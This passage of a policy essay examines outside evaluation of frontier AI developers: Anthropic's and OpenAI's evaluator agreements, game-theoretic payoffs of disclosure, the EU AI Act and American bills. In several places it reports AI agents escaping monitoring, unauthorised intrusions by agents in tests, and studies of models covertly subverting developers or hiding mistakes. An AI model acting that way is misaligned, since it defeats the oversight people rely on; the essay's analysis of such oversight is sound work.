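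The lower tiers are further from what Amodei described. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may give it more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic would pay for this work directly and that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. The open letter opposed this kind of commercial tie. The arrangement also seems to conflict with a requirement reported in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, that evaluators be independent of the developer, for example by not holding its shares or taking its funding. Perhaps Anthropic means to apply that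 standard only to the higher tiers.

Anthropic compared its programme to banking supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But Anthropic chose METR, which works there by invitation, while a bank cannot remove its inspectors.

### OpenAI's summer pilot and November agreements

OpenAI let evaluators in before the chief executive of either company made a promise. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used stayed in the building.

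METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions. They said they expected more openness in future.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators for what it called a first phase. California sued the company the same day. The announcement was probably not a response to the suit, because contracts with four organisations take time to negotiate.

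Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms from Apollo's announcement. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that tough tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The table compares Apollo's terms with those of the summer pilot and of METR's work at Anthropic.

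| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team and duration** | Six people; no end date reported | Two people for three weeks | Six people for four months |
| **Who chose the evaluator** | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff, with an escort | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to the agreed claims; staff selected by OpenAI |
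| **Publication right** | No veto by Anthropic | Broad summary only | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
| **Grounds for redaction** | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| **Can the evaluator disclose redactions?** | Yes, and dispute them | No | Yes, and explain how they affect its conclusions |

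OpenAI's other three agreements are harder to compare because less is known about their terms. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can sample saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that run, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. METR is also to retest OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI wrote that it "intended" to conduct these assessments and had "preliminarily agreed" to the second, so some details were evidently still open.

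Transluce, another research group, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training, as ITPro reported. It has access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer shows some independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because it might one day be for sale to it.

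### What OpenAI can keep out of Apollo's reports

Press accounts give different impressions of OpenAI's power over findings. Mother Jones wrote that the company has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate, while UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that Apollo can publish independent conclusions. Both accounts are consistent with the quoted terms, which set different rules for the scope of the work, its conclusions and the supporting evidence.

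OpenAI has most of the control over the scope. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims and particular models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, but OpenAI decides.

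OpenAI has much less control over the conclusions. Each report will set out its methods and limitations, including questions that Apollo could not assess. But OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact the evidence behind a conclusion. If Apollo found that a training task rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, and OpenAI considered the task a trade secret, Apollo could publish the conclusion and say that OpenAI had removed the evidence. Readers would then have to decide whether to trust Apollo.

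Under an unusual rule on interviews, Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or grudge, but it also lets the company keep an accurate account out of a report if nothing else supports it.

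METR had proposed a stronger arrangement on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose any redactions or limits on access. Private interviews matter because employees may say less if their employer chose them for the interview and knows whom to blame for the consequences.

### Who bears the cost of a flaw

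An evaluator's right to publish affects who is harmed by a flaw. If the evaluator can publish, the developer loses business, but customers can avoid the model or take precautions, and rivals can look for the same fault in their own models. A developer that can suppress the finding keeps its customers, while other people face a risk they don't know about. The developer may repair the flaw in either case, but outsiders can't tell whether it has.

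The worked model roughly shows how this affects the decision to let evaluators in. Suppose evaluators manage to publish a share r of the serious flaws they find, and all clean results are published. If Birch doesn't test, Alder gets 2 − 3r by testing and 0 by staying out. If Birch tests on the same terms, Alder gets 1 by testing and 3r − 1 by staying out. Alder does better to test in both cases if r is below 2/3, so a developer with these invented payoffs would volunteer if it expected to suppress more than a third of its serious flaws.

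This makes weak terms look better than they are, because it assumes that customers trust a clean report from an evaluator who might have been unable to publish a bad one. If customers ignored such a report, the limit on r would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. Developers would then volunteer only on terms that gave the public very little information.

A developer that grants its evaluator strong rights before its rivals do takes an additional risk. Suppose Alder's evaluator can publish everything, while Birch's can publish only half of the serious flaws it finds. The chance that only Alder has a published flaw is then three in eight, and the chance that only Birch has one is one in eight. Alder therefore expects to lose 1.5 worth of business to Birch. In the assurance version of the game, joint testing then gives Alder 1.5 and Birch 4.5, instead of 3 each.

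Birch therefore has no reason to match Alder's terms, even though it is happy to be tested, because matching them would cut its payoff from 4.5 to 3. Alder could also weaken its terms, which would return both developers to 3 but leave half of their serious flaws hidden. Neither developer would be worse off than under full publication, so neither would have a commercial reason to complain, but the public would be harmed by the hidden flaws.

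Birch's incentive changes if customers and governments give their extra trust, worth 2 to each developer, only when both developers grant full publication rights. Birch then gets 3 by matching Alder and 2.5 by granting half. The choice of terms becomes an assurance game, in which a believable promise to match can help. But customers and governments can reward strong terms only if they know them, and contracts between developers and evaluators are usually confidential. Anthropic and Apollo described their publication rights openly, which gave outsiders a way to tell strong terms from weak ones.

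Disclosing redactions helps for a similar reason. Readers of the summer pilot's public summary could not tell whether OpenAI had cut anything from it. If an evaluator can say that the developer removed a passage and what kind it was, a sceptical reader can draw conclusions from the omission.

### Did OpenAI match Anthropic?

Anthropic largely kept its promise in METR's case. METR has employee-like access, with a few exclusions, and can publish without approval. But the programme also has lower tiers in which some evaluators would need permission. Amodei's pledge, as reported, did not mention these tiers, and they make the programme as a whole weaker than the METR arrangement, its best-known part.

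OpenAI's programme does not provide what Altman promised. Under its November terms, evaluators see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. An employee's access is not usually limited to a list of agreed claims and to colleagues selected for each conversation. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's alignment assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had wanted evaluators to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

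Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its criticism with some care. Mowshowitz is friendlier to the programme, but he also concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators and thinks people should be glad the work is happening. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers considered the conditions unacceptable.

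OpenAI wrote that the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that it didn't mention Altman's September pledge. The November agreements probably satisfy the Accord, since it doesn't specify how evaluators should work. The danger of making two promises on the same subject within three weeks is that a company can end up measuring itself by the later, vaguer one. But OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase, and Apollo called its pilot a step towards broader access and disclosure, so OpenAI may yet come closer to the original promise.

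The exchange of pledges had mixed results as a solution to an assurance game. Altman's reply gave Anthropic some assurance that it would not be the only developer to let evaluators in, and two months later OpenAI had signed evaluators. In a simple prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI would have done better to let Anthropic go ahead and then stay out. But it is unclear how much Anthropic's pledge contributed to OpenAI's decision. OpenAI had already hosted METR and Redwood during the summer, and by November it also had the Accord, the Hugging Face attack and several official inquiries to consider. Any of these could have led it to invite evaluators without a promise from Anthropic.

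The pledge did least to settle the terms. Altman promised to match Anthropic before Anthropic had a contract. When Anthropic and METR later agreed on one, OpenAI could see exactly what matching it would require, and offered less. A promise to grant the same access and publication rights within a month of Anthropic's first contract would have been easier to check and more embarrassing to break.

### Uneven terms make uneven evidence

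METR's agreements with both companies should in principle allow fair comparisons. (If the companies did adopt a rule against working at two developers at once, it must apply to METR's individual staff rather than to METR as a whole.) But METR can look across much of Anthropic's work, while its alignment assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. If METR finds more problems at Anthropic, that may be because it could examine more of the company's work. A customer who only counted published flaws would then penalize Anthropic for being more open.

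A developer can get bad publicity even if it gives evaluators only weak publication rights. According to the summary of the summer pilot, METR and Redwood had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents escape monitoring. The findings made the news a week after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this. Readers had no comparable report about the monitoring systems of developers that had kept evaluators out.

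Evaluators also need enough time to make good use of their access. METR and Redwood at first had two days at OpenAI for their separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They ended up with six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Apollo's four months at OpenAI should help. If all six of its people work there throughout, they will have about 16 times as much staff time as the two researchers had in the summer pilot.

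### What evaluators leave out themselves

A right to publish is less useful if evaluators are afraid to use it. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The report on the Hugging Face attack is unusually direct evidence of this. METR and Redwood said they had edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting it.

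Brundage and colleagues could only infer this pressure from evaluators' incentives, but here two respected evaluators acknowledged it in their own work. This suggests that unequal disclosure can influence a report even when the developer has no veto. Evaluators know that a harsh report on one developer may persuade others to stay away, and they may soften it so that they can do future evaluations. The acknowledgement is not evidence of a cover-up, since the two evaluators stood by their findings and said that nothing important to their conclusions had been removed apart from redacted non-public information.

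METR's position at Anthropic reduces some of this pressure, because Anthropic has publicly given up its veto and would look bad if it ended the arrangement after a critical report. But nobody has announced what would happen if Anthropic did end it. The open letter's demand for protection from retaliation addresses this problem, and a guaranteed minimum term would be one way to provide that protection.

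### The other four signatories

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised independent evaluation when they signed the Accord, but did not make Amodei's more specific commitment to embedded evaluators with a right to publish. Like Cedar, the third company in the earlier example, they stand to gain business when evaluators publish flaws found inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

Google and Meta have accepted a more cautious form of outside scrutiny. They joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote one public report.

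The companies kept much more control over the exercise than Anthropic has over METR's current work, so the public learned less. But all four took part together on similar terms, so none had to worry about being the only one examined. METR designed the exercise as a periodic review of companies rather than a test tied to each new model, so a developer cannot escape the next round by changing a model's release date. Companies that have been through it once might accept somewhat stronger publication rights next time if their rivals do too.

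Findings from the newer agreements will take longer. SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and METR has said that its report on Anthropic will describe the limits of its access. Apollo gave no starting date when it announced its four months of work at OpenAI, which would run until mid-March 2027 even if it began immediately.

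## Compulsory testing in European law and in American laws and bills

A developer that sells its most capable models in the European Union is legally required to test them, but the law is less clear about whether outsiders must take part. American states mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents. Congress has several proposals for compulsory testing but has passed none. For Alder and Birch, the most important details of such a law are who must be tested, who does the testing, who sees the results, and what happens to a developer that refuses.

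### Europe's duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could harm public health, safety or the economy across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate such a model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on sale.

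Article 55 does not specify who must carry out the evaluation. The Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", so a developer could argue that testing its own model is enough.

The firmer promise of outside testing is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. In that chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories promise to have their models tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as by their own staff, with two exceptions.

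One exemption covers a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on standard benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference between them that would materially increase the risk. The earlier model must have gone through the full assessment or been on sale before the Code appeared, and the developer must have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This exemption spares scarce evaluators from retesting a cheaper version of a familiar model. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and may use quick benchmarks that would miss an unexpected new ability.

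The other exception applies when a developer searches for a qualified evaluator but cannot find one. The search must start early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable comes forward, the developer can still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. Developers may need this exception fairly often because the field has only a few hundred specialists.

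Under the Code, evaluators who are given access should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, chains of thought, relevant training data and past test results. At least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. In July 2026, almost a year after the duties began but before the Commission could enforce them, evaluators were still complaining that they sometimes had only days to study a model.

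An evaluator must not depend on the developer financially or be under its control when reaching conclusions. One that earned most of its income from a single developer would probably not qualify. The Code's provisions on outside evaluation do not include a right to publish like the one Anthropic gave METR. Developers send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. Officials may therefore learn a lot about a flaw that customers read about only in general terms.

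### What signing changes

The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories of the Code. For signatories, the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the Code, which it says gives them more predictability and less paperwork. Other companies have to show that they comply with the Act by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

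Meta refused to sign the Code, claiming that it restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Meta still has to evaluate its most capable models, but it has not promised the Commission that outsiders will do so. The Commission could decide that in-house testing falls short of Article 55, though it would have to make that case against Meta specifically. Outside testing in Europe is therefore less compulsory than it appears.

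xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and so accepted outside evaluators while declining the chapters on transparency and copyright. Fear of testing evidently did not outweigh the advantages of signing. That is only weak evidence about disclosure asymmetry, however, because a developer that signs the chapter exposes most of its flaws to officials rather than to customers.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

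Only the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). For the first year it could only encourage developers to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require developers to reduce risks, and impose fines. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

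On paper, the EU has strong powers over a developer that refuses to cooperate. Enforcement normally starts with a request for information. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model, then require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A developer can also be fined for ignoring a request or obstructing an evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

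The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents developers in dealings with the office, so his date is probably right. The office asked developers of the most advanced models about safety, monitoring and independent evaluation, and more than 30 other companies about copyright and training data.

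Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later told reporters that the Act requires developers of very capable models to use outside experts for testing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her reading is stricter than the wording of Article 55. If the Commission keeps to it, Meta will have gained little by refusing to sign.

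The Commission's first difficult case was the unauthorised intrusions by AI agents. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that providers should "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that he also raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases. On 6 November the Commission took the milder step of sending OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*.

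On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any fine or recall under these powers.

It may also have trouble proving that the Act covers what happened. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, though not testing in real-world conditions. Experts therefore doubt that it applies to the intrusions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also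 questioned whether the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. If the sceptics are right, European law requires developers to test for dangerous abilities but does little to regulate tests that themselves cause harm.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents had been doing.

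### American states: publishing, reporting and being tested

State laws combine three duties that affect developers differently. A duty to publish requires a developer to describe its safety practices and its own assessments. A duty to report incidents requires it to tell officials when something goes wrong. A duty to be tested lets outsiders look for flaws that the developer may have missed or may not want to find.

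California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

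SB 53 does not require a developer to let an evaluator test its models, but the summary published with a new model must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. When Britain's AISI publishes nothing about a model, customers cannot tell whether the developer refused testing or the test was confidential. A Californian developer that used no outside evaluators has to disclose this, so customers who object can penalise the right company. In the worked model, the rule makes a high K possible, although customers still have to read the summary and care about its contents.

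New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer can comply without giving an outside evaluator access to its models.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. An audit can be broader than a test of a model. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check a developer's claims and its practices across the whole company, including information security, internal use of models and how the company makes safety decisions. An auditor could discover that a company ignored its own warnings, which no test of the finished model would reveal.

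A yearly audit can miss a model that the developer releases and replaces between audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. They recommend extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, as well as continuous automated monitoring. An Illinois audit would therefore work best as a supplement to testing before release.

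### The proposals in Congress

Members of Congress and Anthropic have proposed three quite different arrangements. The American AI Security Act is a House bill. The AEGIS Act is Anthropic's private draft, which the company has shared with members of Congress. The third is under negotiation in the Senate and has not been published.

| | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | Senate draft |
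|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must be tested?** | Developers of powerful models covered by the bill | Developers of very large models that also earn or spend large sums on AI | Developers of the most advanced models |
| **By whom?** | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The developer, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Still in dispute |
| **Who sees the results?** | The NSA | The Commerce Department hears of imminent severe risks; the public gets the developer's reports | Not yet known |
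| **What can the government do?** | Hold up deployment until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations | Ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses an extreme risk | Block a release, subject to challenge in court |

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a model before its first release and again after substantial changes, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review and could extend that by another 30. The June executive order also allows 30 days for a review, but developers can refuse it.

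If the government misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway, MeriTalk reports. This protects companies from an open-ended delay, one of the main fears about licensing. But an overstretched agency would let models through unexamined, and a developer could gain by handing over its documents slowly. The review period should therefore start only once the NSA has everything it needs.

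Anthropic's draft bill relies on private evaluators. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), registered evaluators would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours about an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. The framework behind the draft covers only developers that build very large models and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

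To stop a release, the government would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. On this description, a refusal to be tested would not itself be a reason to halt a release. A developer that obstructed its evaluators might benefit, because officials would have less evidence to show the judge.

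Anthropic has an obvious interest in the design. It already employs evaluators and publishes reports on its models, so compliance would probably cost it less than it would cost some rivals. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which could include the Illinois audits. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the proposal bad, since a single national rule would bind Anthropic too, but Congress has reason to compare it with drafts from people who would not have to comply.

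The Senate draft comes from talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of its terms. Developers would have a duty to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophe, and the government could block certain unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. Senators were still arguing in September over who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts, while Cruz later spoke of a role for "independent judges".

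Another Democrat, Maria Cantwell, who is not part of the talks, offers a possible answer to that argument. Her framework of 7 October calls for continuous testing by both government and private evaluators. An aide said national security experts would be best placed to test whether AI models could help with biological or nuclear weapons, while private evaluators might know more about agents that deceive their operators or escape. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) also reports that the framework would require developers to disclose risks publicly, but that it contains no legislative text and leaves penalties to be settled later.

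None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The House bill went to two committees in November. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it. The proposals may fare better in the next Congress, because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Cantwell could then chair the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department. President Trump could still veto a bill, and he has so far preferred voluntary arrangements.

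### What compulsion repairs

In the original version of the worked model, Alder and Birch both skip testing and each get 0. A rule that requires both to test and publish gives each an expected payoff of 1. Neither has to trust the other, and customers see both companies' flaws. A developer can therefore sensibly support a law that requires something it would not do alone.

But the law has to bind both Alder and Birch. If it applies only to Alder, Alder gets −1 and Birch gets 2. Alder is then worse off than with no law, and customers may move to a model that nobody has examined. Widening a law's coverage can matter more than making its tests stricter.

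Penalties also have to be large enough to change a developer's decision. For a company with worldwide sales of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be €600 million. If the Commission imposed it one time in ten, the expected cost of breaking the rule would be €60 million. At the same odds, California's $1 million penalty for a single violation would have an expected cost of $100,000. Whether either amount exceeds what a large developer gains by hiding a flaw is unknown, but a company could treat the smaller one as a minor business expense. The power to take a model off the market is a stronger threat, because the developer would lose all its sales of that model in the region.

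Compulsory testing can help even when the results stay confidential. In the worked model, confidentiality alone makes testing worthwhile, but a real developer might still decline because a test takes weeks or ties up an unreleased AI model. If the law requires every competitor to test, the delay loses most of its competitive disadvantage. Customers would not learn which model was safer, but they would know that someone had examined each one.

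### Tests passed for form's sake

A developer that must be tested may look for the most lenient evaluator. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and the worked model suggests how this could happen.

Suppose a thorough test costs 1 and leads to repairs worth 2, so its net value is 1, as in the original game. A lenient test costs the same but finds only half of the serious flaws, so its repairs are worth 1 and its net value is 0. Evaluators publish every flaw they find. If Birch uses a thorough test and Alder a lenient one, the chance that only Birch has a published flaw is three in eight, and the chance that only Alder does is one in eight. Alder therefore expects to gain business worth 1.5, more than the 1 it would get from a thorough test.

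Alder also does better with a lenient test if Birch uses one. It gets 0, while a thorough test would give it 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Both developers therefore choose lenient tests and end up with 0, the same as when nobody tested. The law has moved the prisoner's dilemma from the decision to test to the choice of test. Customers may be worse off than before if they believe the law has made both models safe.

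A legislature can prevent this by taking the choice of evaluator or standard away from the developer. The American AI Security Act would do so by naming the NSA. For private evaluators, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. They also recommend standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

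The European Code calls for rigorous, reproducible evaluations and sets qualifications for evaluators, but developers still appoint the evaluators. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, the signatories object that Europe's most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to become able to verify those declarations, including test results. The AI Office can already evaluate models itself, and even occasional checks would make it riskier for developers to rely on lenient tests.

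### Too few officials

Compulsory testing could overwhelm the people who have to carry it out or check it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain, a policy group, found that the AI Office's planned staff and budget appeared inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement and helped write the open letter, so it has a reason to ask for more. But its finding is easy to believe, because a handful of American developers can each spend more on one model than a regulator spends on its whole staff.

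Private evaluators could do part of the work, though there are not enough of them either. Gottheimer argues that they also lack the security clearances to replace government reviewers. This is a good reason to have officials test for weapons and secret cyber abilities, but a weaker reason to have them test for sycophancy, deception or poor internal controls, where a clearance adds little. A law could phase in its duties, starting with the most dangerous models, and charge developers for the cost. Guaranteed demand for tests would also give evaluators a reason to hire, as long as regulators did not approve unqualified firms just to meet a deadline.

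### Secret results

A law can force a developer to reveal flaws to the government without making them public. In Europe the public sees at most a summary of the developer's report, and the Commission has not named the companies that received its August requests. Under the American AI Security Act, test results would go to an intelligence agency. Customers would then depend on officials who may be overworked or reluctant to embarrass an important national company.

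In Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a letter to Senate leaders, 20 organisations asked for mandatory, independent and transparent evaluations. It would be unwise to publish some results in full, such as the details of an unfixed flaw or of a model's help with designing a weapon. But that does not justify hiding who evaluated the model and when, which types of risk the test covered, or whether the developer made the recommended fixes. Publishing those facts for every covered model would expose a developer that had done badly without giving away its secrets, and would let outsiders check that officials treated rivals alike.

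### Small developers

Testing costs weigh more heavily on a small company because it has fewer sales to spread them over. Fines can also weigh more heavily on small companies. The EU's €15 million maximum is more than 3% of turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million, and 30% for a company with turnover of €50 million. The Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, so it need not fine a small company that much, but the possibility might discourage small companies from entering the market.

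The usual reply is to exempt small developers, and the threshold then determines whom the law protects. Anthropic's framework uses money as well as model size, so start-ups would escape most of the burden, but so would a developer that had built a dangerous model cheaply. The EU's presumption is based on computing power, which better reflects what a model can do but may cover a company with little revenue. The Code lets smaller signatories ask the AI Office for support or resources for outside evaluation. When a model is dangerous, this help is better than an exemption, because the developer's small size does not reduce the harm to victims.

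### Developers abroad

A law is hard to enforce against developers with no staff or sales in the country. European rules apply to models offered on the EU market wherever the developer is based, and the late-August requests included Chinese companies, according to Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site. Models released under an open licence are not exempt if they pose systemic risk. But the AI Office would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no European assets, and it cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

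A developer can also keep a model out of a region with strict rules. Residents would then lose the model's benefits but could still be attacked by people using it elsewhere. Most large American developers are unlikely to give up a market as valuable as Europe to avoid a few weeks of testing, but their government may object on their behalf. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the planned proceedings to increase tension.

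This objection deserves attention because, in the worked model, a law that binds only domestic developers puts Alder in the cell where it loses. It supports applying the same rule to imports, and having governments recognise one another's tests so that a developer does not have to repeat them in each country. It is a weaker argument against compulsory testing in the United States, because most of the leading developers are based there and an American law would reach them directly.

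### Rules that reward ignorance

Matthews and Postlewaite showed that a duty to disclose can discourage testing, because a developer with no results has nothing to disclose. California and New York reduce this danger by requiring developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks. A company that published a plan and then ignored it would risk a penalty. But the company writes the plan, so it can choose a shallow in-house assessment, which reveals much less about a model than an outside test.

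Incident reporting has a similar weakness. The European deadlines start when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents poorly has less to report. Anthropic found its three break-ins only after searching more than 141,000 test runs. If a law penalized developers for incidents but not for failing to look for them, Anthropic's lawyers might have advised against the search.

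The best reply is to require developers to search for incidents as well as report them. The European Code partly does this by telling signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, research papers and social media posts, and to make it easy for users and others to report them. None of these sources would have revealed a break-in that its victim had not noticed. Finding one would take a rule that developers keep records of what their agents do during tests and let an outsider examine a sample. A developer would then gain little by not looking, because the outsider might find the incident anyway.

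## Shared incident reporting in aviation, nuclear power and AI

A law can make developers search for incidents, but publishing the results still harms the developers named in them. Pooled disclosure is meant to avoid this harm. Companies or their staff report flaws and incidents to a common body, which shares the lessons without naming the source. Birch could then learn from Alder's mistake without being able to use it to win Alder's customers. The American aviation and nuclear power industries have run such systems for decades, but under conditions that AI developers mostly lack.

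### Pilots report to NASA

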